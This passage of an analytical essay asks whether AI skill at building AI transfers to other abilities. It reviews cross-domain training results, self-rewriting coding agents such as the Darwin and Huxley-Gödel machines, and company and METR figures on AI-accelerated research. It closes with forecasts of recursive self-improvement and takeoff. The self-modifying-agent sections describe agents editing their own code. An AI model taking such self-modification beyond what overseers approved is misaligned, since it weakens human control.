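| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on other subjects helps much more in some subjects than in others. On average, training on another subject improved maths by 82 per cent as much as training on maths itself did. The figure was 50 per cent for science, 12 per cent for puzzles and 11 per cent for logic. Training on logic raised the model's score on knights-and-knaves problems from 21 to 98 per cent but barely helped with puzzles, which also require careful deduction.

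Yang and colleagues think the explanation is pretraining. The base model had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, so practice in almost any kind of reasoning was enough to bring out its mathematical ability. Its pretraining included much less of the logic problems and puzzles, so it needed direct training on them. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) fits this explanation. It covers reinforcement learning in six subjects and finds that mathematics, code and science, all common in pretraining text, readily improve with training in other subjects.

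The science gains are weaker evidence than they look. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. The model scored about 10 per cent before training, 19.6 per cent after training on maths and 21.5 per cent after training on logic. All three scores are below the guessing score, so the gains may only mean that the model gave a readable answer more often.

Training in one subject after another can also undo earlier gains. In a separate set of tests, a model trained only on science scored 38.3 per cent in science. After further training on maths, its science score dropped to 25.4, whereas a model trained on maths first and then science scored 40.8. Mixing the subjects worked better for some of them. A model trained on maths, science and logic at once scored 95.4 per cent in logic, against 88.1 for one trained on logic alone, and lost only about two points in maths.

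This matters for a line of AI systems that keep training their successors on AI design. Unpractised abilities might fall rather than stay flat, as fertility did in dairy cattle bred for milk yield. A fairly small amount of practice in other subjects could prevent this, if whoever runs the training values those subjects enough to include it.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) studied what helps agents, which are models that act over many steps, in settings they haven't trained in. It recommends training them in environments that contain a lot of information and require complex planning, and letting them reason step by step during training. A short course of supervised training beforehand protected some existing abilities but made the agents worse in settings that the course left out.

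### Does code help?

The ability closest to AI design in these experiments is programming, and researchers have long suspected that learning to program helps models reason. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) and *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) both studied the effects of adding code to pretraining text. Such experiments need careful comparisons because, if the total amount of text stays the same, the code replaces other text, and a decline in general knowledge might be due to the loss of that text.

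Cheng and colleagues tested the idea on a small scale during reinforcement learning. They added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's 48,000 maths problems and kept the number of training steps the same, so the model did slightly less maths. It still scored an average of 6.9 points higher on four maths tests than after training on maths alone, but only 2.7 points higher on three coding tests. It also did better on 8 of the 11 remaining tests, although it got slightly worse at using tools and following instructions. These results give some support to Chalmers's example, in which programming goes with other kinds of reasoning. But the comparison used only one training run of each kind, and runs can differ by chance.

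### New abilities or better choices?

Reinforcement learning might teach a model new ways of reasoning, or it might only make the model choose better among those it already has. In the second case, the model will stop improving once it always picks its best method, both in maths and in every subject that benefits from maths training.

Cheng and colleagues looked for both effects by collecting 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after its maths training, and grouping the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a method that was absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. For example, on a question about finding where one pattern occurs close to another in a piece of text, all 16 of the base model's answers compared the positions pair by pair, while 11 of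 the trained model's answers used a faster search. The faster search may still not have been new to the model, since the base model might have used it if it had tried a hundred times.

They therefore also gave both models 1,024 attempts at each problem. In most cases, especially in maths, the trained model was more likely to succeed on the first attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts. We would expect this if training mostly makes good methods more common and rare ones rarer. One exception was BoxNet, a task the base model could hardly do. Maths training raised Qwen's first-attempt success on it from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent, and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent.

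This account also explains how training can help one ability and harm another. If maths practice makes a model more likely to use certain methods on every task, it will do better on tasks that need those methods and worse on tasks that need others. Cheng and colleagues prove this for a simplified mathematical model in which a system first chooses a method and then carries it out. Their model resembles Thomson's theory that tests draw on shared processes, except that in their model strengthening one process makes the others less likely to be used.

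### Agents that rewrite their own code

In all of these experiments, people decided how to improve the model. Chalmers's argument depends on systems that improve systems, and the closest laboratory equivalent is a coding agent that works on itself. A coding agent is a language model plus an ordinary program that gives the model tools and controls what it is sent and what happens to its replies. Since that program is code, the agent can edit it.

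Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that does this repeatedly. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for a real coding agent, so the Darwin version makes a change and tests it. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours those with high scores and those with few offspring so far.
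2. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes one new feature and edits its code to add it.
3. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does reasonably well.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the fixing of real software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. The agents gave themselves finer tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to make several attempts and pick the best. The archive was useful because the best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents.

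To test whether the agents had also become better at improving agents, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version's progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the later agents in the full system were better at making improvements than the original.

The improvements carried over to other coding tasks, though unevenly. The agent that had developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. The agent that had developed on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points more than the original.

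Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that better scores on coding tasks indicate better coding, and that better coding indicates a better ability to improve oneself, since self-improvement also involves editing code. In Chalmers's notation, they assume that G goes with G′. If high-scoring agents are often poor at improving themselves, the system will spend much of its effort building new agents from the wrong parents.

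### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, measured how well this assumption holds. They judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's "clade-metaproductivity" is the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to reach by the end of the search:

$$\mathrm{CMP}(a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'\in C(a)}U(a')\right]$$

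Here C(a) is the final clade of agent a, U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves, and 𝔼 is the average over all the ways the search might go. Dairy breeders similarly judge a bull by his daughters' milk.

Suppose agent A solves 50 per cent of tasks and its best descendant 52 per cent, while agent B solves 40 per cent and its best descendant 55 per cent. A search that selects agents by their current scores will usually build on A, although B leads to a better agent. Wang and colleagues call this the metaproductivity-performance mismatch.

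To see how common it is, they took the trees of agents that three systems had grown and calculated how closely the figure each system used to choose parents correlated with the score of each agent's best descendant. The Darwin machine and a similar system, SICA, use the agent's own score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the share of attempts that succeeded across the agent and all its descendants. For the comparison, the researchers left out the branch containing the best descendant, since including it would have made the prediction circular.

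| System | Basis for choosing parents | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin | Agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley | Pooled score of the clade | 0.78 | 0.63 |

These correlations give more weight to agents that had attempted more tasks. Without this weighting, the correlations are 0.41 and 0.36 for Darwin and 0.51 and 0.87 for Huxley.

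An agent's own score therefore only weakly predicts its best descendant's score, accounting for 7 to 20 per cent of the variation. SICA's run on SWE-bench may be an example of an agent doing well at its tasks but badly at improving itself. The best agent in the run solved half the tasks, but partway through the run, SICA's attempts to modify itself kept failing because they involved more text than the language model could take in.

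The correlation is probably weak partly because the scores are noisy, and better measurement would raise it. An agent that can solve half of all such tasks will score below 44 or above 56 per cent about a third of the time when it attempts only 60 of them. The best agents in these trees scored between 50 and 57 per cent and the first agent scored 40 per cent, so errors of that size are large compared with the real differences between agents.

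Another feature of the measure raises the correlation instead. A child is a copy of its parent with one change, so a parent that scores 50 per cent will tend to have children that score about 50 per cent, even if it is bad at making improvements. The best descendant's score reflects this inheritance as well as the parent's skill at making improvements. If Wang and colleagues had correlated each agent's score with how much its descendants *gained*, the result could have been even lower, or negative, because high scores leave less room for improvement.

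With its method of choosing parents, the Huxley machine produced a slightly better agent than the Darwin machine did. From a starting score of 40 per cent on the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley machine reached 56.7 per cent, the Darwin machine 53.3 and SICA 50.0, so the gap between the first two is only two tasks. The difference in processor time is clearer. The Huxley machine used 517 hours and the Darwin machine 1,231, although some of that saving comes from testing and modifying agents in parallel. A longer run on all 500 tasks, with a better initial agent, raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent.

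### When the task isn't coding

The Darwin machine works on coding tasks because coding and self-improvement require similar skills. In a follow-up, *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example that a better poet would not be better at editing its own code. They split the agent into a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. Both agents belong to the same program.

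The researchers also tested the new system on predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and on writing the scoring rule by which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. It predicted acceptances correctly 71 per cent of the time, where guessing would be right about half the time. The original Darwin machine scored zero on that task in its typical run, because its instructions for self-improvement were written for coding. It reached 59 per cent after the researchers rewrote those instructions by hand for each task. The new system did slightly better than this rewritten version on both tasks, but with only five runs of each, the difference could be chance.

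In the most informative experiment, Zhang and colleagues took agents that had developed on these two jobs and moved them to a third, grading solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems. They transferred either part of the agent alone, both parts or neither, and allowed 50 rounds of changes during which the meta agent stayed fixed.

| Part transferred | Gain in marking accuracy | 95 per cent interval |
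|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

The transferred agents were useless at marking when first transferred, but their meta agents were good at building marking agents. Chalmers's indirect route requires this pattern, in which the capacity to create systems with H rises although H itself does not. The meta agents had learned habits useful for almost any job, such as recording the results of every change and keeping notes. In one note, a meta agent wrote that version 55 of the paper reviewer was accurate but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two.

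However, the gain of 0.62 overstates how much the meta agents had learned. The starting score was zero because the original agent's answers weren't in the required format, so some of the gain came from fixing the format, which allowed the language model's existing ability to count towards the score. The advantage also shrank with time. When Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents keep changing too and ran the system for 200 rounds, it reached 64 per cent with the transferred agents and 61 per cent without them, a difference that chance could explain. The transferred skill therefore saved time but may not have raised the final score.

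### The part that stays the same

None of these systems changes its language model. The agents rewrite the program around it to make better use of abilities the model already has. Retraining the model would be far more expensive, and the Darwin paper leaves it for future work. The model's abilities therefore limit how much the agents can improve through rewriting, and in Chalmers's terms, most of the system's G is fixed from the start.

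The Darwin machine developed its agents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Zhang and colleagues substituted the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench, no better than before, but the best evolved agent rose from 50 to 59.5 per cent. At least in this case, a better program and a better model seem to help each other, so a system that could improve both might improve considerably more.

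These experiments have also run for few generations. The Darwin machine's 80 rounds produced at most 80 new agents, spread over many branches, so the line from the first agent to the best one is much shorter than 80. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The Huxley machine's rule for when to create a new agent allows only about 55 agents in 800 task attempts. Neither machine is likely to have come close to the 49 successive generations in Chalmers's example.

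The tasks are short as well. An agent repairs one software fault or grades one solution, and gets a score soon afterwards. People chose the tasks, and in the main experiments they also fixed the rules for scoring agents and selecting parents. An agent can improve under these conditions without deciding which problem is worth working on or waiting months to find out whether it was right.

### AlphaEvolve, a narrow design tool

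A system can also help improve language models without modifying itself. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better programs in roughly the way the Darwin machine searches for better agents. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs that each solve the user's problem to some degree. A language model makes altered versions of the better programs, an evaluator scores them, and the cycle repeats. The user normally supplies the evaluator.

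People have used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and for parts of AI development. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for science, lists scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits and improving the code that multiplies matrices, an operation that takes up much of the computing in training a language model. AlphaEvolve can improve such components without being able to plan a research project or judge its results.

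Such narrow skill can still have broad effects. Faster matrix multiplication speeds up training whatever the model is learning, so the next model may improve at medicine and diplomacy if its developers use some of the saved time for general training. The tool's skills don't affect whether they do.

AlphaEvolve's users also still have to do some of the hardest work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts used it on mathematical problems. The experts had to describe the problem and write a first program, and they often discovered only from the early results which conditions they had forgotten to state. They needed many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

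## AI research done by AI in laboratories, and forecasts built on it

AI companies now use language models for much of the everyday work of building the next model, and in 2026 some of them began publishing figures on this work. In these figures, the models are much better at engineering than at research judgement. The figures contain almost nothing about abilities that AI research doesn't use.

### What the companies count

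Anthropic rates its AI research and development on a scale designed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, where a system would spot a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution by itself.

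Anthropic's own models produce the ratings from internal messages and documents. The result also depends on how you divide work into tasks. If a project consists of 99 pieces of code and one decision about what to build, Claude can lead 99 per cent of the tasks without making that decision.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours.

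OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output in every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. That small share is weaker evidence of poor planning than it seems, because a decision to drop a project takes only a few words, far less output than the thousands of lines needed to code one. Researchers may also keep such decisions for themselves even when an agent could make them well.

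An internal study that Anthropic published in October 2026 gives a better idea of what now delays the work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. But these agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for instructions, decisions, feedback or approval. An agent waiting for approval may be capable of going on alone, so we can't attribute all of the waiting to poor judgement by the agents.

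Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement directly. According to gentic.news, the best model chose a better next step in a research session than the human did 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. So models' judgement about small decisions seems to be improving along with their coding. Anthropic still considers people better at choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends.

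The companies reported all of these figures themselves, using different definitions, so you can't tell from them whether Anthropic or OpenAI has automated more of its research.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change.

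*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how you analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if you include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If progress was 1.9 times as fast overall, AI help alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast, because 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72.

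That is compatible with the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, in which Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Anthropic put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more in that card. In a later card, for Haiku 5.5, it gave a factor of 1.7. METR's figure is higher partly because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

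AI systems helped with research, and the resulting models improved faster on a general index. This is the closest thing so far to a real case of skill at building AI raising other abilities. But people still directed the research, and *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement. Such an index could rise just as fast even if the models' diplomatic skill hadn't changed.

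Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic was concerned that the details could help other developers go faster. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this.

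In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model gave a much larger figure, estimating that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and pointed out that people find it hard to calibrate such estimates.

The employees' answer and METR's could both be right because of weak links. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job is only 1.8 times as fast. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that AI is speeding up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his summary of METR's conclusion, which is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions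 to model training on its own.

### Two research projects from start to finish

The companies' figures mix the work of people and machines. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, separated the two by giving agents the questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect changes in a table's data that could mislead the model using it.

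Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, a separate budget for processors, and full web access. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented processors that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People fixed one fault in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 colleagues predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

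The papers themselves were poor:

| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents' first ideas were reasonable, and both reviewers recognised them as similar to their own early approaches. The problems began with the experiments. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after 5 hours. The other agent considered six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours based on small tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

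Each agent could send its drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. In about 15 rounds, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never went back to look for a better approach. They finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

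This suggests that current models recognise bad research more easily than they repair it. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. If the pattern is real, developers could use the AI reviewer's verdicts to train models to do better research, which would support Yudkowsky's view that a capable system can get around a bottleneck.

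They also ran a small test of design capacity. After the pilot runs, they gave a newer model, Claude Fable 5, the logs of what had gone wrong and asked it to improve the agents' tools and instructions. It made sweeping changes, gave too much weight to a single result and didn't address the main problems. However, Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so this result may be weak evidence of what the model could have done without those limits.

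The team repeated the tables project using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and got a similar result. The agent did better at finding realistic data but made no original contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this. The scores are low enough that I doubt bias explains the rejections, but it could have affected how the team interpreted the failures.

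### Is judgement separate from coding?

Kirgis's results don't show that coding and research judgement are unrelated, since two abilities can improve together while one remains much weaker. Among people, too, many competent engineers could get the experiments running, but few could write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days. The original authors needed months. An ordinary human programmer might well have produced working code and a rejected paper, as the agents did, so the results don't establish that AI abilities are more uneven than human ones.

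They do count against the assumption that a system which codes extremely well must also be good at research. Whether anyone can check the answer seems to be a better predictor of success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which models try to reproduce the results of published papers by rerunning their code, so someone else has already chosen the question and the method. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had almost solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

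These rejected papers are consistent with METR's finding of a doubled pace, because a company can speed up its research by giving agents hundreds of well-defined jobs while people choose the direction. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

### From AI research to everything else

Forecasters have to estimate, with no observed case to go on, how long after AI masters AI research it would overtake people at everything else. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, divides the path into stages. First, AI takes over all the coding at an AI company. Then a superhuman AI researcher takes over the rest of the research. Later, AI matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and finally it far surpasses them.

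The move from coding to research depends on what the group calls research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The group measures an AI's research taste against the spread of skill among human researchers, using the gap between the median researcher at a leading AI company and the best one as its unit. It calls an AI researcher "superintelligent" if it is ahead of the best human by twice that gap. It defines broad superintelligence similarly, but uses the gap between the median professional and the best humans across virtually all cognitive tasks.

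Measuring AI by the differences between people brings back the problem of scale. Suppose the best researcher learns four times as much from an experiment as the median one, and a superintelligent researcher exceeds the best by twice that gap. If we measure the gap as a ratio, the superintelligent researcher learns 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much as the median. If we measure it as a difference, the figure is only 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 times. The gap is also smaller than it would be among people in general, because AI companies hire only from the top of the range.

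We can't work out from the spread of research skill how far an AI that excels at AI research still is from being an excellent doctor or diplomat. The calculations behind *AI 2027* start with an estimate of how long human researchers alone would take to close this gap, then adjust for how much AI would speed up the research. If humans would need 50 years, for example, a 250-fold speedup would cut that to about ten weeks. With METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup, it would still take about 26 years.

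This forecast assumes that superhuman AI researchers can build the abilities that AI still lacks, such as diplomacy, not that those abilities come with research skill. It follows Chalmers's indirect route and adds dates. A wide gap in ability can then close very quickly. But the estimate of how long humans alone would take is a judgement that no measurement supports. Dividing it by AI's speed-up also works only for research that AI can accelerate, which excludes slow tests in the real world.

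METR's findings are relevant to the early part of the scenario. Mowshowitz judges that a doubled pace puts progress several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, and notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But a company could be ahead of schedule in automating its research without being any closer to building an AI diplomat.

### Which comes first?

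Some forecasters define artificial general intelligence in a way that assumes skill at AI research goes with other cognitive abilities. In his 2023 talk *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson defined it as AI that could fully automate AI research and development. He thought software progress might then become about ten times as fast, unless bottlenecks such as diminishing returns prevented it. Calling such a system "general" is harmless if automating AI research requires nearly every other ability, but otherwise the name hides the gap between the system's skill at AI research and its other abilities.

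In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, expected broad automation to come first. They argued that a researcher's job involves much more than abstract reasoning, including using many kinds of tools, coordinating with others and keeping a long project on course. By the time AI can do all of that, it should be able to do many other jobs too. On this view, there would be no long period in which AI was superhuman at AI research but mediocre at other work.

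Kirgis's experiments support half of this argument. The agents could do the technical steps but couldn't run a project, so research does seem to need more than its most easily automated parts. There is little evidence for the other half, that the missing skills are general. Knowing when to abandon a failing approach sounds useful in any job, but a model might learn to do it only in machine-learning experiments.

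METR's estimate supports the other side's view on timing. If AI has already made Anthropic's progress much faster while working mainly as an assistant, progress can accelerate before AI can do a researcher's whole job. Companies also have an obvious reason to train models for their own research first, and coding is easy to check. I therefore expect AI's ability to do AI research to be ahead of most of its other abilities for a while, though not necessarily until it is superhuman at research.

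How long the lead lasts depends mostly on whether research judgement transfers to other fields. One could test this by training a model to choose better machine-learning experiments and checking whether it also makes better choices in medicine, business and diplomacy. If it improved in all of them, the forecasts with a short gap would be much more plausible. If it improved only in machine learning, each other field would need its own training and source of feedback.
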